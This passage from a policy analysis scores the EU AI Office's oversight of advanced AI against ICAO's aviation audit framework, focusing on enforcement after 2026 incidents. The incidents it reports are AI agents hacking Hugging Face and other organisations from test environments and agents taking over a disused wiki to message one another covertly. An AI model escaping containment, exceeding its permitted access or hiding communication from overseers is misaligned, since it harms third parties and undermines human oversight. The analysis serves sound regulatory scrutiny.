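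Hugging Face did notice the attack and disclosed on 16 July that it came from an AI agent. The company said it had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for smaller technology companies, pointed out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released.

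Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). One official added that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). For OpenAI, this presumably means before its own statement of 21 July, because Hugging Face had already published its account by then.

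### Reports that only providers have to make

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code of Practice, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission has published a reporting template, which should make reports from different companies easier to compare.

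OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, however, Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because the Act exempts tests before release. The notification made that question less urgent, but another company could still rely on the exemption.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's notification was on time. If the five days ran from the end of the breach, they ended on 18 July. But OpenAI did not notice the breach at first, and the date of its notification is not public.

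A third case shows how much depends on the provider. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known about it for weeks. The company has since filed an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the planned measures, but would not say when this one had arrived. Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any.

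ICAO expects everyone in aviation to report the safety events they know about. Under the AI Act, a victim such as Hugging Face has no duty to tell the AI Office anything. At the Scientific Panel's October meeting, experts raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Question 8.1 is not shown because, although the Act requires serious incidents to be reported, outsiders cannot see whether the Office keeps the reports in one searchable place. Without a common database, officials could easily miss that two companies had reported the same weakness a few months apart. A strict reader could fail the Office on this question because the Act's reporting duty covers so few people and events. That would lower the high score for CE-8 to 80%.

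### What the Commission has asked for

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage in ICAO's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | Identifying the problem |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible. | Identifying the problem |
| 31 July | Anthropic discloses its incident. The Commission says it is in talks with both companies. | Identifying the problem |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its work and tightens security. | Correction by the company alone |
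| By 9 October | The Commission sends both companies formal requests for information. | Identifying the problem |
| 24 November | Replies to a second round of requests arrive. | Identifying the problem |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings. | Possible escalation |

The date of the second replies comes from a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), which also says that the Commission has not found either company in breach of the Act.

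A request for information sets a deadline for an answer, but it does not specify what a company must correct or set a deadline for a corrective plan. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, but that was a shortcoming in the evidence and not necessarily in the companies' safety measures.

The Commission has been blunter in public. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. That remark does not identify a specific deficiency, so a company could not write a corrective plan from it. The Office may have sent more precise letters in private, so question 8.2 is scored as "not shown".

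### What the companies changed themselves

OpenAI stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks, increased security and introduced stricter monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (see CE-6), though not necessarily in response to the July incident.

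Both companies may have done what was needed, but ICAO would still expect the authority to decide whether the measures were sufficient. A pause, for example, gives a company time to fix a problem but does not fix it.

The Commission's November questions covered such changes, so the answers could be the basis for a corrective plan. By early December the Commission had had the answers for less than two weeks. That is too soon to treat the lack of a decision as a failure, so question 8.3 is not shown.

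Verification will be harder than asking questions, because here the Commission would need to check the environment in which a company tests its models, whereas Article 92 provides for evaluations of the model itself. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. The Commission could argue that this includes a test environment, but a company could dispute that, particularly for an unreleased model.

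Even with full access, a short test would prove little. Suppose a model still escapes from its repaired environment in 1% of runs. The probability that officials see no escape in *n* independent runs is:

**P(no escape) = 0.99^n**

If a faulty repair still allowed escapes in 1% of runs, a test of 20 runs would have an 82% chance of finding none, so the repair would usually pass. It takes 299 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A 1% escape rate would be far too high for a company that runs thousands of tests, so officials would have to examine the design of the environment as well as count escapes.

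### Commitments and orders

Under Article 93, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

Binding commitments are the closest equivalent to the corrective plan in ICAO's cycle. The company proposes corrections, the authority decides whether to accept them, and the company faces consequences if it breaks its commitments. For the July incidents, a company could commit to separating its tests from the internet and letting outsiders check the separation every six months.

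The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Regnier mentioned recalls in September. A recall would have little effect on a research model that never left the company, so commitments about testing would be more useful in these two cases.

### Fines and proceedings

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

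The Commission can also fine a provider for how it responds to an investigation. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough on its own for a fine. This could matter if OpenAI's or Anthropic's replies are incomplete.

The incidents themselves are a less certain basis for a fine. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect, so OpenAI could argue that the power does not cover earlier conduct. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to pre-release tests, though a Commission official told Euronews that it does once an escaped model affects the EU market (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

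A failure that continued after 2 August would be easier to punish. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company's risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn, the July date of the break-in would matter less.

Before fining a company, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time if it gives reasons. It also gets access to the Commission's file, with protection for other companies' secrets. The implementing regulation does not set a deadline for the Commission's decision. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January, so a fine is unlikely until well into 2027.

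Interim measures are faster, but they require an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that at first sight suggests the provider has broken the law. There is no public record of the Commission using them. It had little reason to in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had contained the attack before the Commission's powers took effect.

### Whether the Commission escalates step by step

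ICAO wants enforcement to be proportional, gradual and consistent. The Commission's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic fits its stated policy of trying dialogue before using formal powers. It held talks in July, found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, sent formal requests and then sent more detailed ones. Question 8.4 is therefore satisfactory.

This is the most generous verdict in CE-8. The Commission has not published what would make it move from one enforcement step to the next, and ICAO wants detailed enforcement procedures for staff. Question 5.1 already covers internal procedures, so their absence from the public record does not count again here. A more serious doubt is that the Commission has so far only asked questions. If the replies show a serious breach and the Commission takes no further action, the verdict should change.

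The Commission faces pressure both for and against strong enforcement. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks EU leaders to follow the requests with every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. The EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. An enforcement policy with published criteria would make it easier to see whether such threats had influenced a case.

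### Closing a case without solving the problem

The Commission must close proceedings by a formal decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. ICAO, by contrast, closes a finding only after verifying that the state corrected the deficiency. For example, the Commission could close a case because the Act did not apply to a test, even though the test environment remained unsafe. A company could also pay a fine without fixing anything.

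The rules on reopening a case are closer to ICAO's approach. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the measures it requested do not work, if a company breaks its binding commitments or if the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information. It can also reopen them if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But officials will notice these things only if they keep checking after the case is closed, and the regulation does not require them to.

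The time limits also put little pressure on the Commission. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to an absolute limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission could in principle impose a fine as late as July 2036 for conduct that ended on 13 July 2026. Complex cases need time, but ICAO aims to resolve safety issues while they still matter, and AI companies replace their leading models within months.

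Question 8.5 is scored "not shown" because the Office could be tracking every open issue in an internal system. ICAO also wants accident investigators' recommendations tracked this way. The AI Office receives no such recommendations, and that gap already counts under question 1.5.

### An investigator who does not assign blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigators are independent of the aviation authority, so they can criticise its oversight. They can send recommendations to anyone who could make flying safer. ICAO expects the state to set timelines for addressing these recommendations and to monitor progress until they are fully carried out.

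The AI Office investigates incidents and also prepares the Commission's decisions on fines. An engineer who tells it frankly how a test went wrong may help prevent the next incident, but may also supply evidence for a penalty. The threat of a fine for misleading answers discourages lying but does little to encourage a company to mention a mistake that nobody has asked about.

Victims may also hesitate to volunteer documents for proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who does so agrees that the company under investigation may get access to them, subject to confidentiality rules. Hugging Face, for example, might not want OpenAI's lawyers to read about its security.

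Other known inquiries into the incidents could also end in liability. The US Federal Trade Commission sent formal demands to both companies in October, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His view suggests there may be more to learn from the incident than who was at fault, though it does not excuse OpenAI.

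The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI. An independent report could test that account and draw lessons for other developers. Küsters, for example, concludes that being able to detect a problem in the record of one model's reasoning is different from raising the alarm across millions of records. An investigator could turn a point like this into a recommendation to every provider and check a year later which providers had acted on it.

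Keeping both tasks in one office avoids splitting the few people who understand these models between two competing bodies. It also lets the office use the Commission's power to compel answers, whereas an investigator without legal powers would depend on voluntary cooperation. Aviation shows that a state can pursue both learning and punishment, because the authority can still run its own inquiry and impose penalties.

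The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, which makes it a candidate to investigate without assigning blame. But it also helped with the November questions, so companies have reason to see it as part of enforcement. To take on the role, it would need a separate mandate and a rule that the Commission could not use statements made to it as evidence for a fine.

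Governments could also set up a shared body to investigate AI incidents. ICAO has a manual for regional organisations that investigate accidents for several states. A similar body would suit incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer was American and some of the affected customers were in the EU.

### Whether confidentiality explains the gaps

The Commission could reply that it has done much more than it can make public, because it has to protect business secrets. A detailed account of how a company contains its models could help attackers, and publishing a suspected deficiency before the company has replied could be unfair. 黃 reports that Regnier confirmed the second round of replies on 25 November but refused to say how many incidents there had been.

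This is a good reason not to fail the Office for the missing evidence, and it is why four of the five verdicts are "not shown". But it would not satisfy an ICAO auditor, who could ask to see the confidential files. ICAO does not close its own findings just because a state says it has dealt with them. An auditor would want the letter notifying the company, the plan, the official's acceptance of it and the test results showing that the plan had worked.

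The Commission could also publish more than it has without breaching confidentiality. The regulation allows it to demand a non-confidential version of any document, with a short description of what the company has removed. It could use these to publish a register with one line for each serious incident, giving the date of the report, the deadline for a corrective plan, the date officials verified the corrections, and whether the case is still open. None of those dates would help an attacker, and the Commission could delay an entry until the company had fixed the weakness.

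## Adding up the score and testing it

Of the 40 questions, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, satisfies six and fails 12. Another 21 cannot be settled from the public record, and one does not apply. This gives a low score of 15% and a high score of 69%. The range is so wide that neither figure means much without the individual verdicts.

### The 40 verdicts

| Element | Satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Not shown | Not applicable | Low score | High score |
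|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-1: Legislation | 1.2, 1.4 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 | – | – | 40% | 40% |
| CE-2: Regulations | 2.3 | 2.1, 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 25% | 50% |
| CE-3: Organisation | 3.1 | 3.2, 3.4, 3.5 | 3.3 | – | 20% | 40% |
| CE-4: Technical staff | – | – | 4.1 to 4.5 | – | 0% | 100% |
| CE-5: Guidance and tools | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | – | 20% | 80% |
| CE-6: Approval | – | 6.1, 6.4, 6.5 | 6.2, 6.3 | – | 0% | 40% |
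| CE-7: Surveillance | – | – | 7.1 to 7.5 | – | 0% | 100% |
| CE-8: Resolution | 8.4 | – | 8.1, 8.2, 8.3, 8.5 | – | 20% | 100% |

With 39 applicable questions, the totals are as follows.

| Questions | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| CE-1 to CE-5 (establishment) | 5 ÷ 24 = 20.8% | (5 + 10) ÷ 24 = 62.5% |
| CE-6 to CE-8 (implementation) | 1 ÷ 15 = 6.7% | (1 + 11) ÷ 15 = 80.0% |
| All eight elements | 6 ÷ 39 = 15.4% | (6 + 21) ÷ 39 = 69.2% |

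Averaging the eight elements' scores, as ICAO did in 2011, gives almost the same result, 15.6% and 68.8%. The results differ slightly because CE-2 has only four applicable questions.

The range for establishment lies entirely inside the range for implementation, so the scores cannot show whether the Office is better at establishing oversight or at implementing it. That was the main thing ICAO's division of the elements might have revealed.

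Six of the 12 failures (1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 6.1, 6.4 and 6.5) come from the AI Act, so only the European Parliament and the Council can fully correct them. The Commission could deal with most of the other six itself.

### Three changes to the assumptions

Some of the choices behind the total are debatable, so this section tests alternatives. The first treats CE-6 as not applicable, because the EU's legislators decided not to require approval before release. The second counts the Code of Practice as binding rules, which turns question 2.1 into a pass. It does not change the result for question 6.1, because under the Code the company still decides whether to release a model.

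The third change leaves out six questions on which even a well-prepared authority might have little to show after four months. They cover testing before release (6.3), supervising outside experts (7.5) and dealing with breaches (8.2 to 8.5). The other questions about practice stay in, because the Office could have written a surveillance programme or built an incident database before August.

| Version | Satisfactory | Not satisfactory | Not shown | Low score | High score |
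|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | 6 | 12 | 21 | 15.4% | 69.2% |
| CE-6 not applicable | 6 | 9 | 19 | 17.6% | 73.5% |
| Code counted as binding | 7 | 11 | 21 | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Six questions about practice left out | 5 | 12 | 16 | 15.2% | 63.6% |
| All three changes | 6 | 8 | 15 | 20.7% | 72.4% |

In every version, the Commission fails at least a quarter of the questions, and about half remain unsettled. None of the changes affects CE-1 or CE-3, so four findings hold in every version: the Commission has no power to enter premises, there is no independent investigator, there are too few staff, and promotion is combined with supervision.

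Two other conclusions depend on the assumptions. Approval before release is a weakness only if CE-6 applies. The detailed rules (CE-2) score between 25% and 50% without the Code and between 50% and 75% with it. A reader who accepts the Code as regulation therefore has no strong reason to call them a failure.

A few verdicts were also close. A stricter reader could fail the Office on testing facilities (5.3), unannounced checks (7.3) and incident reporting (8.1), and treat graduated enforcement (8.4) as not shown. The range would then be 13% to 62%. Giving the Commission the benefit of the doubt on both internal models (1.1) and the Code (2.1) would make it 21% to 74%.

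### How the pattern compares with ICAO's averages

The world average for effective implementation was 68.67% at the end of 2024. ICAO also publishes averages for each element and region. Its European and North Atlantic region, with 56 states, is much larger than the EU.

| Element | AI Office, low to high | World average, 2024 | European and North Atlantic average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-1 | 40% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
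| CE-2 | 25–50% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| CE-3 | 20–40% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| CE-4 | 0–100% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| CE-5 | 20–80% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CE-6 | 0–40% | 74.0% | 82.8% |
| CE-7 | 0–100% | 63.1% | 76.8% |
| CE-8 | 20–100% | 57.1% | 70.5% |

Worldwide, states score highest on CE-1, CE-2, CE-6 and CE-3, the four elements on which the AI Office cannot score above 50%, whatever its unseen files contain. They score lowest on CE-8, CE-7 and CE-4, where 14 of the Office's 15 verdicts are "not shown".

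An outsider can prove a failure only where the evidence is public, so the Office's proven failures are bound to cluster in law and organisation. Its true results for training or surveillance could be lower than its 40% for legislation. The scores therefore don't show that the Office's pattern is the reverse of a typical state's.

The comparison suggests that a good law is harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. A state can base its aviation law on the Chicago Convention and its annexes, and ICAO has seen improvement in states that adapted or adopted regulations from elsewhere, but the EU had no comparable model for its AI law.

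The averages also hide large differences between regions. In Western and Central Africa, states average 82.6% for legislation and 35.7% for resolving safety issues, a gap of 47 points. In the European and North Atlantic region, the gap is 14 points and the weakest element is qualified staff. If the Office resembles that region's aviation authorities, which is unproven, its training records may need closer review than its enforcement files.

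Comparing individual requirements is safer than comparing percentages, and it shows that some of the Office's failures are common among states. Only 44% of states have set up an independent accident investigation authority. About 45% do not ensure that their aviation or investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff. A similar share have not finished setting up a comprehensive surveillance programme for their airlines, and around 40% have no working procedures for graduated enforcement against airlines.

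### Why the total cannot be ranked against a state's

The AI Office's high score of 69.2% is almost identical to the world average of 68.67%, but this is a coincidence and does not show that the Office is an average regulator.

One reason is the small number of questions. Suppose ICAO drew 39 of its own 790 questions at random for a state whose full score was 68.67%. The standard error, a measure of how far such a result typically strays by chance, would be:

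**√(0.687 × 0.313 ÷ 39) = 0.074, or about 7 percentage points**

The state could easily score anywhere from 54% to 83% on the short list with the same oversight. The 40 questions used here are not even a random sample of ICAO's.

The states also had a chance to prepare. ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a presentation of lessons from the July 2024 audit, describes preparations that began in January 2023. US officials held mock audits, looked for vulnerabilities and acted on them before the auditors arrived, then supplied evidence during the visit. Nobody at the Commission has made such preparations or supplied evidence for the 40 questions.

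The presentation also criticises the auditors for lacking coordination on what they were looking for, and the audit for giving the US no way to resolve disagreements about consistency during the visit. An audited party has an interest in making such complaints, but they are a reminder that official verdicts also depend on judgement.

A fairer benchmark would come from translating the 40 questions back into aviation and scoring a few national authorities using only public documents. If an authority with an official score of 90% came out at 30% to 95%, the Office's range would be less alarming, whereas a result of 70% to 95% would make the Office's low score more worrying.

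### Whether any verdict resembles a significant safety concern

None of the 40 verdicts is comparable to ICAO's most serious finding, which applies when approval holders operate below the minimum requirements and create an immediate risk.

Providers of general-purpose models hold no approvals, so a reasonable equivalent would be a provider that is breaching the Act in a way that creates immediate danger, while the Commission knows and lets it continue. The July incidents showed that the danger can be real, but by early December the Commission had not found either company in breach.

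The verdict would change if the companies' replies showed that a developer, in breach of its duties, was still testing hacking agents in an environment with a route to the internet, and the Commission then waited for ordinary proceedings to finish instead of using interim measures. That would come close to a significant safety concern.

The gap on internal models under question 1.1 could be just as dangerous, but it does not fit the definition because a developer cannot fall below a requirement that the Act does not impose. In aviation, international standards would supply the missing minimum. Finding no equivalent concern is therefore less reassuring for AI than it would be for an airline regulator.

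### Whether higher scores mean safer flying

All of this assumes that ICAO's elements measure something that matters for safety. ICAO's main evidence for this is a chart comparing fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024 with a projection based on the best rate before the audits.

The projection assumes that, without audits and the other changes since 1999, the rate would never have improved on its previous best. But fatal accidents were already falling over the period as a whole, and aircraft kept improving. If the rate had fallen by only 3% a year for reasons unrelated to audits, it would have more than halved in 25 years (0.97^25 ≈ 0.47). That fall would look the same on the chart as a benefit of the audits.

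ICAO also cannot compare audited states with similar unaudited ones, because it has audited nearly every state. Comparing states with high and low scores is the next best method.

ICAO's *2011 State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) says that scores correlate with accident rates but does not say how strongly. Its regional figures for 2010 show that the comparison depends on whether one counts all accidents or only fatal ones. North America had an average score of 93%, far above any other region, and 3.3 accidents per million departures. Asia scored much lower but had a slightly better accident rate, 3.1. However, nine of Asia's 24 accidents were fatal, and none of North America's 35 were.

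States with more traffic also tend to score higher, according to the same publication. They may have more money for inspectors, but also newer aircraft and better airports. Anyone relying on a simple correlation would attribute the effect of all three to the inspectors.

In *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, Spence (2013) found that fatality rates fall as states' compliance with ICAO's standards rises. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

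A later article, *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015), used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, such as crash deaths. It again linked compliance to fatalities, but also found that fatality rates were associated with a state's GDP and population. Because the article grew out of the thesis, the two are better treated as one piece of evidence than as two independent ones.

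Accident investigations offer a different kind of support. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, cites an analysis by IATA, the airlines' trade association, in which deficient state oversight was a contributing factor in 33% of commercial accidents over five years. Analysts make that judgement after a crash, when it is easier to see what an inspector should have noticed, and the analysis leaves out the many well-supervised flights that had no accident.

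Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that states with better oversight have fewer deaths, but it does not show how many lives a higher score saves. It is also not direct evidence about AI.

### The United States and the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States scored 91 out of 100 in ICAO's 2007 audit, against a world average of 56, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008). Robert Sturgell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said the audit "validates our systems approach to safety". ICAO did not audit the country again for 17 years.

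During that time, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. The FAA had certified the aircraft and had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, as US law allowed.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed poor FAA oversight as well as Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness. The United States had a law, a certification process and rules for supervising delegated staff, but these did not ensure that an official understood MCAS.

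ICAO's elements cover these weaknesses, under CE-4 and CE-7, but a score of 91% did not reveal them, perhaps because it was over a decade old by the time of the first crash. Serkan Simitcioglu, who leads the audit programme, said in an interview in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old audit results, though ICAO has made no decision.

The crashes also show a problem with comparing a state's score with its own accidents. The airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, but the American regulator, the FAA, had approved the design. Counting deaths by the airline's home country would miss the FAA's part in them. AI oversight has the same problem, because a model approved or tolerated in one country can cause harm in another.

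More recent evidence supports this. The 2024 audit found no significant safety concern in the United States, according to an internal FAA meeting that The Air Current reviewed. But the US Transportation Department's inspector general, in an audit that ran from May 2024 to December 2025, found that staff shortages, high turnover and inappropriate use of virtual inspections had compromised the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines (Halldale's *FAA Oversight of United Airlines Maintenance Hampered by Staffing Shortages, Audit Finds* (2026)). According to Newsday, inspectors also had trouble accessing and using the airline's safety data, which kept them from fully evaluating risk trends.

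These findings do not contradict each other. The threshold for a significant safety concern is high, and ICAO's auditors had only nine working days on site to examine a country with 5,692 air operators. They could easily miss an overstretched office that supervises one airline.

The score still has some value despite the American case. When the auditors returned in July 2024, the last fatal crash of a US passenger airliner had been in February 2009, as The Express Tribune noted. The next was a collision near Washington in January 2025. It seems that a country can have a high score and very safe airlines at home, and still fail seriously at one specialised task. If the AI Office ever scored 90%, the most useful next question would be who there understands the newest models well enough to challenge a provider's account of them.

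### What a poor result costs

ICAO cannot fine a state or close its airports. After a Boeing 737 lost cabin pressure and crashed in August 2005, Greece asked ICAO to track corrective action in depth and put pressure on states where necessary, according to AeroSafety World (2008). ICAO pointed to its follow-up procedures and the release of audit results to all states. In 2025 it recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985, so deficiencies are accumulating faster than ICAO can confirm their correction.

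Publicity adds some pressure, but states have often limited what is published. By mid-2008, the public could download results from the current round of audits for 28 of the 190 member states. Half of these had released only a one-page chart that rated each element from 1 to 10. Such a chart can embarrass a government, but it doesn't show what the government needs to fix. The other half had also published the full report, which averaged 152 pages and included the individual findings.

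The heavier penalties come from other governments. The FAA assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards. If it downgrades a country, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those carriers' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and later restored its rating.

The EU's air safety list is harsher because it bans airlines from European airspace. A ban can cover every airline certified in a state if the EU does not trust that state's oversight. In ICAO's audit of February 2007, Indonesia fell short on 45% of what ICAO checked, compared with an average of 40% among the 66 states audited by then. That July, the EU banned all Indonesian airlines, and it lifted the last restrictions in 2018. The audit was not the only reason for the ban, as Indonesia had also had several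 serious crashes.

Both penalties make poor oversight expensive for the industry, which gives airlines a reason to press their government for a better regulator. Neither penalty follows automatically from an ICAO score.

The European Commission maintains the EU's air safety list, but no comparable list applies to its own oversight of AI. The European Parliament can question the Commission, the EU's courts can annul its decisions and the European Court of Auditors can examine its spending. None of them regularly checks whether the AI Office has the staff, procedures and surveillance that ICAO would expect, and no foreign government has to decide whether to recognise the AI Office's work.

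The incentives for companies are different too. A Mexican airline lost business when the FAA lost confidence in Mexico's regulator, whereas an AI model provider loses nothing if the AI Office has too few evaluators, and may face fewer difficult questions.

An outside review could still take place if the Commission wanted one. ICAO runs a voluntary programme that assesses regional oversight bodies for a fee, and states can use the resulting score to judge how much confidence to place in the tasks they delegate. It completed the first assessment under the revised programme in October 2024, for an agency of the East African Community. The Commission also has a member on the group advising ICAO on the future of its state audits, so it has access to people who know the method. Reviewers with security clearance could examine the AI Office's files and publish only their verdicts. This would settle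 most of the 21 open questions without revealing a provider's secrets.
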